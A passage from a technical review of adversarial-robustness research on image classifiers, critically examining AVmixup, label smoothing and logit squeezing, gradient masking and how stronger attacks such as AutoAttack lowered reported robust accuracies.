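Lee and colleagues also don't report CW results for Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, the other two data sets in their main experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AVmixup raised the accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 under PGD-20 from 13.14% to 20.31%, while label smoothing with $\lambda=0.8$ reached 15.43%. AVmixup also raised clean accuracy from 41.67% to 54.27%. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a WRN-16-8 under PGD-20 from 58.22% to 61.90%, while smoothing reached 59.75%. Lee and colleagues expected a smaller effect on SVHN because poor robust generalisation is less of a problem on simple images. But Rice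 and colleagues found nearly the same decline from robust overfitting on SVHN as on CIFAR-100. If AVmixup worked mainly by preventing this decline, it should have helped more on SVHN than it did.

### Attacks made on another network

To check for gradient masking, Lee and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another. If a network's own gradients mislead an attack, perturbations from a different network may fool it more often than a direct attack does. AVmixup passed this check, classifying 68.51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the perturbations came from the network with one-hot labels, compared with 58.23% under a direct PGD-20 attack. Lee and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from real robustness.

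The check is too weak to support that conclusion. The AVmixup network also passed it on CIFAR-100, with 44.78% accuracy under transferred PGD-20 examples and 38.49% under direct ones. But CW-20 lowered accuracy to 23.46%, so direct PGD-20 had missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the test images. Transferred examples could not reveal this because they are weaker than either direct attack.

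AVmixup had the highest accuracy under transferred attacks in every comparison, but it also had a higher clean accuracy. With perturbations from the one-hot network on CIFAR-10, AVmixup and both smoothed networks kept about 73% of their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, AVmixup kept about 60%, while the smoothed networks kept 66% to 67%.

### How much depends on the settings

An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows how sensitive AVmixup is to $\gamma$ and the two label weights. The fourth column below is calculated from these settings and gives the label's true-class weight at the ordinary adversarial example.

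| γ | λ₁ (image) | λ₂ (vertex) | True-class weight at the ordinary adversarial example | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 92.88% | 7.43% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 92.59% | 14.07% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 91.29% | 42.49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 90.12% | 47.36% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 92.63% | 53.19% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 91.78% | 51.43% |
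| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 92.04% | 49.33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 84.93% | 53.06% |

With the labels of the main experiments but $\gamma=1$, robust accuracy is 7.43%, below the 10% expected from guessing. This happens because the vertex is then the ordinary adversarial example, with a uniform label. The loss is lowest when all ten classes tie at exactly the distance the attack can reach, so a perturbation slightly stronger than the one in training is enough to cause an error. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so AVmixup's high clean accuracy can occur without any robustness.

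The third and fifth rows are more useful to compare because their labels are almost the same between the image and the ordinary adversarial example. Over that range, the true-class weight falls from 1 to 0.50 in one and to 0.55 in the other. The main difference is that with $\gamma=2$ the training examples extend past the ordinary adversarial example, to twice the perturbation. Robust accuracy is 42.49% without the extension and 53.19% with it. Much of AVmixup's benefit may therefore come from larger perturbations in training instead of softer labels. Wang and colleagues also reduced robust overfitting by strengthening the training attack, but their method lowered clean accuracy considerably. AVmixup may avoid that loss because it uses nearly clean images and soft labels.

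Lee and colleagues explain the larger $\gamma$ geometrically. PGD takes many small steps and can leave a pixel value short of the limit, so the line has to extend further to cover the allowed range. An attack that takes one full-sized step moves values to the limit, so $\gamma=1$ is enough. Their text reverses the best values of $\gamma$ for the two kinds of attack, but their results fit the explanation.

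The ablation is also inconsistent with the main results. Its fifth row has the same $\gamma$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as the main experiment, but AVmixup's accuracy under PGD-10 is 53.19% in the ablation and 62.67% in the main experiment. Lee and colleagues do not explain this difference of 9.5 points, which is more than twice the spread among the four settings with $\gamma=2$. If the lower figure is typical, AVmixup is no more robust to this attack than plain smoothing with $\lambda=0.8$, which reached 53.49%, and its only advantage is higher clean accuracy.

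### The combination with Feature Scatter

AVmixup achieved its highest figures when combined with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that perturbs the images in a batch together, based on how they relate to one another. Lee and colleagues expected these more varied perturbations to help against attacks other than PGD. On CIFAR-10, adding AVmixup to Feature Scatter raised accuracy from 69.74% to 82.31% under PGD-20 and from 60.77% to 71.88% under CW-20. The gains were similar on SVHN, from 58.67% to 73.65% under PGD-20 and from 51.23% to 67.06% under CW-20. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by only 2.0 points under PGD-20 and 5.9 under CW-20.

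These figures need more scrutiny than the others, partly because of the labels. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination used $\gamma=1$, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0.7$, so the label gives the true class more weight on the perturbed image than on the original. With ten classes, the logit gap that minimizes the loss grows from 2.2 at the original image to 3.0 at the perturbed one. This is the opposite of softening labels as an image moves away from the original. A network that learns to be more confident in the direction of the training attack may also steer a gradient attack in the wrong direction.

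The ablation fits this suspicion. Lee and colleagues tried six pairs of label weights with $\gamma=1$ on CIFAR-10:

| λ₁ (image) | λ₂ (vertex) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Robust accuracy (CW-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 93.07% | 53.42% | 56.72% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 92.82% | 57.67% | 55.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.25% | 71.55% | 63.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.94% | 74.43% | 62.87% |
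| 0.5 | 1.0 | 92.11% | 78.70% | 62.96% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 92.37% | 82.31% | 71.88% |

Accuracy under PGD-20 stays below 58% in both settings where the label softens along the line, but exceeds 71% in the other four, where the true-class weight stays level or rises. Even a small change to the labels, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 0.7 to 0.5, reduces this accuracy by nearly 11 points.

Another warning sign is that the one-step attack FGSM sometimes raised accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the combined network classified 78.92% of images correctly under FGSM and 78.62% without an attack. With $\gamma=2$ on CIFAR-10, the setting with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 reached 95.86% accuracy under FGSM and 95.20% without an attack. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AVmixup's close fit to the distorted images it trains on. They reject label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation,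 as an explanation because Feature Scatter is designed to prevent it.

Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to test Feature Scatter alone on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 36.64%, down from the published 60.6%. The combination's results under PGD and CW are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against AutoAttack.

### Why AVmixup does worse against other attacks

Lee and colleagues noticed the weak CW results and blamed linear interpolation. They think a network trained on points along straight lines generalises "tightly" to the features it sees there, so it becomes very robust to the attack used in training but may not withstand others. They therefore consider the variety of perturbations in training more important for AVmixup than for ordinary adversarial training.

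They tested this idea with random noise instead of attacks. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8 levels. The figures are medians over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.52% | 85.80% |
| Mixup | 95.93% | 88.97% |
| Noisy images | 92.77% | 92.96% |
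| Mixup of noisy images | 92.56% | 94.85% |

The network that combined mixup with noise did 2.3 points better on noisy images than on clean ones. With noise alone, the difference was only 0.2 points, so interpolation seems to tie the network more closely to the kind of image in its training set. But this mixup blends different photographs, and none of the four networks was attacked. The experiment makes the explanation plausible for AVmixup but doesn't test it.

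The explanation is also not very reassuring. CW-20 differs from PGD-20 only in the loss it uses, so a network that was robust within the perturbation budget would withstand both. If AVmixup's robustness is specific to the perturbations that PGD finds, then PGD-20 accuracy overstates how robust the network is, whatever the cause.

Lee and colleagues note a related drawback in their conclusion: AVmixup uses linear interpolation without regard to the nature of adversarial examples, so the user has to search for suitable settings, which can take a long time.

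### Later tests of AVmixup

Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, reran AVmixup as a baseline for their own method. They used the same architecture and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-20 for every method, so the comparison was not against an overfitted baseline. On CIFAR-10, AVmixup reached 65.01% under PGD-20, higher than in the original experiments, while one-hot labels reached 50.80%. AVmixup therefore gives an advantage under PGD beyond what early stopping provides. Under CW-20 it reached 54.8%, close to the original 53.63%, so the gap between its accuracy under the two attacks grew from about 5 points to 10.

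Adachi and colleagues could not match the published CIFAR-100 figures for AVmixup, even after adapting the official CIFAR-10 code. In their tests, it reached 27.05% under PGD-20 instead of the original 38.49%, and 19.80% under CW-20 instead of 23.46%. Both of the new figures are lower than those Lee and colleagues reported for plain smoothing with either value of $\lambda$, and the CW-20 figure is also lower than their result for one-hot labels.

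Their ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the interpolation from the labels. It uses $\gamma=1$ and draws the strength of the smoothing at random during training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 85.83% | 50.80% |
| Smoothing only | 86.33% | 54.78% |
| Interpolation only | 89.60% | 44.70% |
| Interpolation and smoothing | 93.97% | 60.96% |

Interpolation with one-hot labels makes the network more accurate on clean images but less robust, as we would expect from training on weaker perturbations. Adding soft labels raises both clean and robust accuracy, the latter by 16 points. Soft labels therefore seem essential to AVmixup's results under PGD. This ablation has no CW results, so some of the 16 points may again be specific to PGD.

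Adachi and colleagues also varied the attack budget. AVmixup's accuracy dropped sharply once the budget exceeded the 8/255 used in training, more so than with one-hot labels. They took this as a sign that the network had overfitted to one budget. We would expect some of this drop from the labels in the worked example, since they become uniform at twice the training perturbation and so training does not push the network to stay confident there.

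Some of their other figures look wrong. The network with one-hot labels had only 30.16% accuracy under CW-20, against 47.35% in the original experiments, so their CW comparisons with that baseline are unreliable. Attacks generated on another network lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as direct attacks did. For AVmixup, the figures were 64.86% and 65.01%. Perturbations usually lose some effect when they transfer, so such close agreement for every network suggests an error in the test.

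AutoAttack would give a more reliable estimate, but AVmixup seems to have no published AutoAttack result. Lee and colleagues presented the method at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2020, three months after AutoAttack appeared. Croce and Hein's main results don't include AVmixup, and neither do the CIFAR-10 defences that Liu and colleagues tested with their adaptive attack.

Even without such a test, the CW-20 result caps the original CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy at 53.63%. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for TRADES under AutoAttack, so AVmixup could lead TRADES by at most about half a point under the same attack, and only if AutoAttack found almost no errors that CW-20 missed.

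## Does label smoothing make a model robust, or only harder to attack with gradients?

On CIFAR-100, AVmixup's accuracy was 15 points higher under PGD than under the CW attack, which suggests that soft labels can make adversarial examples harder for an attack to find without removing them. Experiments have confirmed this for label smoothing without adversarial training. One smoothed network kept 75% accuracy under PGD but less than 1% under a better attack. Smoothing within ordinary multi-step adversarial training does not seem to have this effect. But when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on several defences that combined soft labels with an altered training attack, robust accuracy was 24 to 40 points lower than published.

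### How a soft label can mislead an attack

PGD works only if the gradient of the loss leads from the original image to an adversarial example. With the true class as a one-hot label, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Extreme confidence is a common cause of gradient masking. If $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every weight in this formula is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients vanished almost everywhere for this reason. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes similar zero gradients in networks trained on voting data. Label smoothing prevents this cause of gradient masking because it keeps $p_y$ well below 1.

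Smoothing also makes the logits smaller, but small logits are not a sign of robustness. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treat the network as linear near an image and estimate the smallest $L_\infty$ perturbation that turns class $y$ into class $k$:

$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\|_1}.$$

Dividing every logit by ten divides the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the adversarial example stays exactly where it was.

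An adversarial example may become harder to find, however. Suppose one wrong class has a logit 3 above the other wrong classes. Its weight in the gradient is then about 20 times theirs, and PGD concentrates on raising that class. If the logits shrink tenfold, its lead is 0.3 and its weight is only 1.35 times theirs. The attack now lowers the true class relative to all the wrong classes together, although raising a single one would be enough to cause an error. An attack on the smoothed loss would do even worse, since that loss also rises when the network becomes too confident in the correct answer.

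The shape of the loss surface near the image can also hinder gradient attacks. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that label smoothing makes this surface smooth close to the training images but leaves adversarial examples a little further away. Their proof relies on the claim that smoothed labels always give weaker training gradients, which is false for confident predictions. If $p_y=0.99$, the gradient for the true logit has size 0.01 with a one-hot label and 0.09 with $\lambda=0.9$. Their description of the surface could still be right. If it is, larger steps or more distant starting points should find adversarial examples that ordinary PGD misses, which is easy to test.

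### Checks for gradient masking

Several comparisons can expose a masked gradient. If the gradients are not masked, an attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and a direct attack should succeed more often than perturbations made on another network. Once an attack has enough steps, further steps, random restarts or a different loss should make little difference. Attacks that use no gradients should do worse than those that do, and accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that a larger budget only enlarges the region an attack can search and does not repair a misleading gradient, so a model that fails at large budgets is more likely to owe its accuracy at small ones to real robustness.

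A network can pass these checks and still have a misleading gradient. Naseer and colleagues found that Feature Scatter and AVmixup generally passed the standard checks, yet both lost much of their robust accuracy under a new attack. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020) describe a subtler problem with losses that subtract one logit from another, such as the CW loss. The gradient of one logit can dominate that of the other and push the attack in a poor direction. Their attack first works on the two terms separately. Six of the 17 defences they examined had this problem, and their attack lowered the accuracy of these defences 2% further than the best existing single attack did.

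### Smoothing as a substitute for adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues credit David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow with first observing, in 2016, that label smoothing made networks more robust. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow used it as a low-computation replacement for distillation, a defence that the CW attack later broke. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several ways to regularise logits, including logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits to the loss.

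Shafahi and colleagues wanted the robustness of adversarial training without its extra computation. They noticed that adversarial training shrinks the gap between logits, the numerator of $\varepsilon_L$, but shrinks the difference between their gradients even more. They asked whether shrinking the logits directly, by smoothing or squeezing, would have the same effect. With smoothing alone, robust accuracy on MNIST was 0% under 40-step PGD. It rose to as much as 83.6% when they also added Gaussian noise to the training images, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. They think the noise keeps the gradients small on images that differ slightly from those in the training set.

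The CIFAR-10 model is a large network (a Wide-ResNet) trained with much stronger label smoothing than usual. The noise levels below are standard deviations on the 0–255 pixel scale, and both attacks use 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy (CW loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (λ = 0.145), noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing (λ = 0.28), noise 30 | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
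| Logit squeezing, noise 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Logit squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The smoothed and squeezed networks also resisted transferred attacks better than the adversarially trained one, with about an eighth of the computation per training step. But only logit squeezing beat adversarial training under both direct attacks. Every smoothed network's accuracy fell below 43% under at least one of them.

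With $\lambda=0.19$ and noise of 30, one smoothed network classified 33.89% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, but only 2.04% under single-step FGSM and about 10% under transferred attacks. Unless the evaluation was faulty, PGD missed many adversarial examples because the network's gradients were misleading.

Shafahi and colleagues checked for masking on a squeezed network instead. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 52.3% to 49.9%, and an unlimited budget lowered it to zero. At a budget of 50/255, however, its accuracy was still 14.5%, which is better than guessing. An attack that can change every pixel value by a fifth of its range should lower accuracy further. Increasing the number of steps on the CW loss from 20 to 1,000 reduced accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that the network was less robust than an adversarially trained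 one under such strong attacks.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, compared four ways of handing out the probability that smoothing takes from the true class:

- Standard smoothing divides it equally among the wrong classes.
- Adversarial label smoothing gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit.
- Boltzmann smoothing spreads it over the wrong classes but favours those with low logits.
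- Second-best smoothing gives it to the wrong class that the network considers most likely.

They proved that each method amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the gap between the true class's logit and those of the classes that receive the probability taken from it. They explain why this helps with the same linear approximation as Shafahi and colleagues, but with a 1 in the numerator instead of the logit gap. This leaves out the main drawback of smoothing, which is that it also shrinks the gap.

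Their accuracy under attack looks too high to come entirely from real robustness, given how little the labels change. On MNIST, a small network with $\lambda=0.995$, which moves half a percent of the label's probability, had 81.5% accuracy under the basic iterative method, a repeated version of FGSM, at a budget of 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The same network with one-hot labels had 0%, and an adversarially trained one had 49.8%. Stronger smoothing did much worse, with only 16.5% at $\lambda=0.6$. Halving the budget to 0.2 raised the accuracy of the $\lambda=0.995$ network by only 0.2 points, so the larger budget barely helped the attack, which was probably stuck.

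On CIFAR-10, Boltzmann smoothing raised a ResNet's accuracy under the CW attack from 1.5% to 23.1%. Goibert and Dohmatob state in a footnote that they ran too few iterations of this attack and that more "would have broken the models". They ran so few because the attack is slow on large networks.

### What stronger attacks found

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already tested logit squeezing with Gaussian noise. On MNIST, their squeezed network had 70.6% accuracy under PGD with the usual 40 small steps. Using more and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 random restarts reduced it to 5.0%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16/255, the squeezed network's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7%.

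Their MNIST experiment is directly relevant to the later claims of Shafahi and colleagues, who report a network with nominally the same penalty, noise and attack budget. That network had 72.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, close to the 70.6% in the earlier experiment. The architectures differed, but the similar accuracy suggests that an attack with many restarts would have broken that network too. Shafahi and colleagues used much more noise and a stronger penalty on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST result applies less directly there.

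Restarts matter because squeezing leaves the loss surface with many local peaks. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led PGD to an adversarial example. A single start was also not enough for SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them exactly. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a large network (WideResNet-34-10) on CIFAR-10 with smoothed labels but without noise or adversarial examples. They chose $\lambda=0.19$, which left the other classes 0.09 each, because this setting did best against PGD. All attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255.

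| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| The same 20 steps on the CW loss | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| MultiTargeted (18 restarts, different target classes) | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
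| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy (AutoAttack's first component) | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| ODI (20 restarts from varied starting points) | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

The smoothed network looks the most robust of the three against the attacks in the first five rows, but it is by far the least robust against those in the last three. Attacking it with more but smaller steps raised its accuracy by almost 11 points, and switching to the CW loss barely changed it. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, and ODI (Output Diversified Initialization) picks starting points where the network's logits differ widely. Their success is consistent with a loss surface that misleads attacks near the image but not farther away.

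Transferred attacks also broke the smoothed network, so an attacker does not need access to it. Perturbations that Fu and colleagues made with PGD on an ordinary network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while the network trained in the style of Mądry and colleagues kept 85.15%. The starting point again mattered in the original, $L_2$ form of the CW attack. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the search started from the photograph and 8.49% when it started from a black image, whereas the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks changed by less than 1.5 points.

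Fu and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the narrow range of the logits, which ran from about −5 to 15 with one-hot labels and from about −0.08 to 0.7 with $\lambda=0.19$. In their one-dimensional example, the smaller range moves the decision boundaries further from the image, so an attack that follows the slope of the true class's logit no longer reaches a boundary within the budget. But a smaller range does not by itself move a boundary, and the transferred attacks show that most images do have a boundary within the budget. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the underlying reason.

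They say smoothing gives incomplete robustness, but still recommend it where someone needs a low level of defence quickly and with little computation. The transfer result undermines this advice, because an attacker could train an ordinary network and use its adversarial examples against the smoothed model.

### Soft labels combined with adversarial training

The answer is less clear when the network also trains on adversarial examples. Croce and Hein tested three such methods on CIFAR-10. Feature Scatter uses smoothed labels, while adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training change the labels along with the images. The table shows two versions of bilateral training and, for comparison, Mądry and colleagues' model, which uses one-hot labels. The budget is 8/255 throughout.

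| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Auto-PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral training (R-MOSA-LA-4) | 58.6% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training (R-MC-LA-4) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
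| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

All four networks with soft labels had seemed far more robust than plain adversarial training, but all four turned out to be less robust. Three of them were less accurate under the gradient-free Square Attack than under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. The model of Mądry and colleagues was more than 8 points more accurate under Square Attack, as it should be. Testing with Square Attack alone would still have overestimated the robustness of every soft-label defence by more than 20 points.

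These networks also fail differently from the one Fu and colleagues trained. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy nearly eliminated that network's accuracy but had little effect on these. A loss based on logit differences lowered their accuracy much more, especially when the attack targeted one wrong class after another. Feature Scatter's accuracy was 64.42% under cross-entropy, 48.96% under the untargeted version of this loss and 37.29% under the targeted one. We would expect this if shrunken logits spread the cross-entropy gradient over too many wrong classes. But these defences differ from ordinary adversarial training in more than their labels, so the comparison does not show that the labels caused this pattern.

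To isolate the effect of the labels, Naseer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a deliberately weak attack, which shifted each image randomly by up to six times the budget, took one FGSM step, and clipped the perturbation back to 8/255. The network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% with one-hot labels and about 75% with soft labels that gave the true class a weight of 0.25. Most of this effect disappeared when they replaced the single FGSM step with ten attack steps, as in ordinary adversarial training. The gradient masking in this experiment therefore came from combining soft labels with a one-step training attack.

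To expose gradient masking, they built an attack guided by a second network whose gradients are not masked. The attack rescales the target network's logits using the second network's. It also pushes the target's output on the perturbed image towards the second network's output and away from the target's own output on the clean image. The table gives results for larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100 steps of PGD and 50 of the guided attack.

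| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, guided attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack, soft labels | 72.9% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 1.6% |
| Feature Scatter | 68.6% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| AVmixup | 70.4% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial training, smoothed labels | 46.8% | 44.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES, smoothed labels | 53.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25.4% |

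On CIFAR-100, the first three methods have almost no robustness left. Even before the guided attack, Auto-PGD on logit differences had reduced Feature Scatter to 3.0%. The network listed as AVmixup may combine AVmixup with Feature Scatter, because its label settings, 0.5 and 0.7, match those the AVmixup paper used for that combination on CIFAR-10.

With ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, however, PGD overestimates robustness by no more than 3 points, even though the smoothed labels give the true class a weight of only 0.5. The overestimate is about as large with one-hot labels. Naseer and colleagues conclude that heavy smoothing does not cause masking here but can make a network less robust. As evidence of the lost robustness, they cite TRADES on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the guided attack was 52.8% with one-hot labels and 51.9% with smoothed ones. In their other five comparisons,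 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points higher with smoothing. Differences this small, probably from single training runs, are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

The masking objection is therefore strong against smoothing used alone or with a weak training attack, but much weaker against smoothing added to multi-step adversarial training. It also does not account for the gains from Dong and colleagues' rectified labels or from ReBAT, which appeared under AutoAttack. However, a multi-step training attack does not always prevent masking. AVmixup used one and still showed a gap between its accuracy under PGD and under CW, perhaps because its labels change with the size of the perturbation.

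AutoAttack has since become the standard test for image defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it on more than 120 models. There seems to be no 2025 or 2026 re-test of the early smoothing defences, but researchers in other fields still use smoothing for robustness. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reports that it makes language models such as BERT significantly more robust to popular attacks. Text attacks change words rather than pixel values, so the failures on images don't show whether that gain is real. *DeepTrust* (2025), a detector of Android malware, blends each label with a simpler model's prediction, partly because hard labels can produce brittle decision boundaries when training data are scarce.

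## How much do label smoothing and image mixing add under strong attacks?

Under AutoAttack, uniform label smoothing adds less than one percentage point of accuracy to adversarial training with early stopping, and sometimes nothing. Mixing different images and their labels adds up to about 3 points when combined with weight averaging, although augmentations that keep one-hot labels give part of that gain. With a large set of generated training images, mixing stops helping, but mild smoothing still adds about half a point.

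### Uniform smoothing

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran the cleanest test in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, changing only the amount of smoothing. They trained on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD and took between 0.1 and 0.4 of the label's probability away from the true class, so $\lambda$ ranged from about 0.9 to about 0.6. They evaluated each network at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, so any gain comes on top of early stopping.

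| True-class weight (λ, approximate) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, 1,000 steps on the CW loss | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-hot) | 48.51% | 50.64% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.9 | 48.76% | 50.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.8 | 49.20% | 51.07% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.7 | 49.24% | 50.96% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.6 | 48.83% | 50.54% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

Under AutoAttack, the best setting adds 0.7 points of accuracy on the smaller network and 0.8 on the larger one, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The gain shrinks once $\lambda$ drops below about 0.7 to 0.8. At $\lambda=0.6$, the smaller network loses 0.1 points under a 1,000-step attack on the CW loss. The WRN-34-10 results also show a mild form of the problem with gradient attacks, because lowering $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.6 continues to raise accuracy under PGD-10 but reduces it under AutoAttack.

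Misleading gradients can't explain the whole gain, however, because there was still an improvement of up to 0.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.9 on the WRN-34-10 under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. Pang and colleagues attribute the benefit to better-calibrated confidence, since these networks classify only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly but one-hot labels train them towards certainty. They still advise careful evaluation of new defences that use smoothing.

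Gains this small are close to the variation between training runs. When Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network five times, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.10 points. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.23 points over ten runs in a different set-up. A gain of 0.7 or 0.8 points is probably real by either standard, but one of 0.25 could easily be chance.

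The benefit also shrinks when the rest of the training improves. Pang and colleagues combined smoothing with Softplus, a smooth activation function, on the still larger WRN-34-20. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.64% with one-hot labels, 53.66% at $\lambda\approx0.9$ and 53.39% at $\lambda\approx0.8$. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved the WRN-34-10 by 3.5 points, more than four times the best gain from smoothing.

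This may explain why smoothing looked much more valuable in the AVmixup experiments. According to Pang and colleagues' survey of training settings, the one-hot baseline in those experiments used the lower weight decay and no early stopping.

### Smoothing the labels of extra images

Gowal and colleagues tested smoothing both with and without extra data. They took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, and used labels from an ordinary, non-robust classifier. They expected smoothing to offset the errors in these pseudo-labels.

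The table gives robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The attack combines AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD with MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn. On the final models, robust accuracy under this attack is within 0.1 percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| λ | Original labels smoothed, no extra images | Original labels smoothed, with extra images | Only pseudo-labels smoothed |
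|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-hot) | 50.80% | 58.41% | 58.41% |
| 0.991 | 50.65% | 58.86% | 57.97% |
| 0.982 | 51.13% | 58.46% | 57.98% |
| 0.955 | 50.91% | 58.34% | 57.65% |
| 0.91 | 50.26% | 58.66% | 57.72% |
| 0.82 | 51.25% | 58.89% | 58.10% |

Smoothing only the pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy at every strength, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and Gowal and colleagues called it detrimental. But the drop has no clear relation to the amount of smoothing. Moving less than one percent of the probability lowered accuracy more than moving 18 percent, which is odd if smoothing itself causes the drop. The one-hot figures are averages over ten runs, while each smoothed figure comes from the better of two runs, chosen on validation images. That choice should slightly favour smoothing, so there is at least no sign that smoothing corrected the noisy labels.

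Label smoothing may be the wrong correction because it makes every label equally uncertain, including the many correct ones, while the classifier's mistakes fall on particular images.

Smoothing the original labels changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points in either direction. At $\lambda=0.91$, it hurt the network trained without extra images, although Pang and colleagues had found a small improvement at nearly the same strength. Gowal and colleagues left smoothing out of their final recipe, which combined TRADES, a larger network, a different activation function and weight averaging. Without extra images, the resulting network reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.5 points above the previous best.

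### Three ways to combine mixing with an attack

From two labelled images and a mixing ratio $m$, mixup produces

$$x_m=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad y_m=m\,y_i+(1-m)\,y_j .$$

Adversarial training must also perturb the image, and the trainer can do the two steps in different orders:

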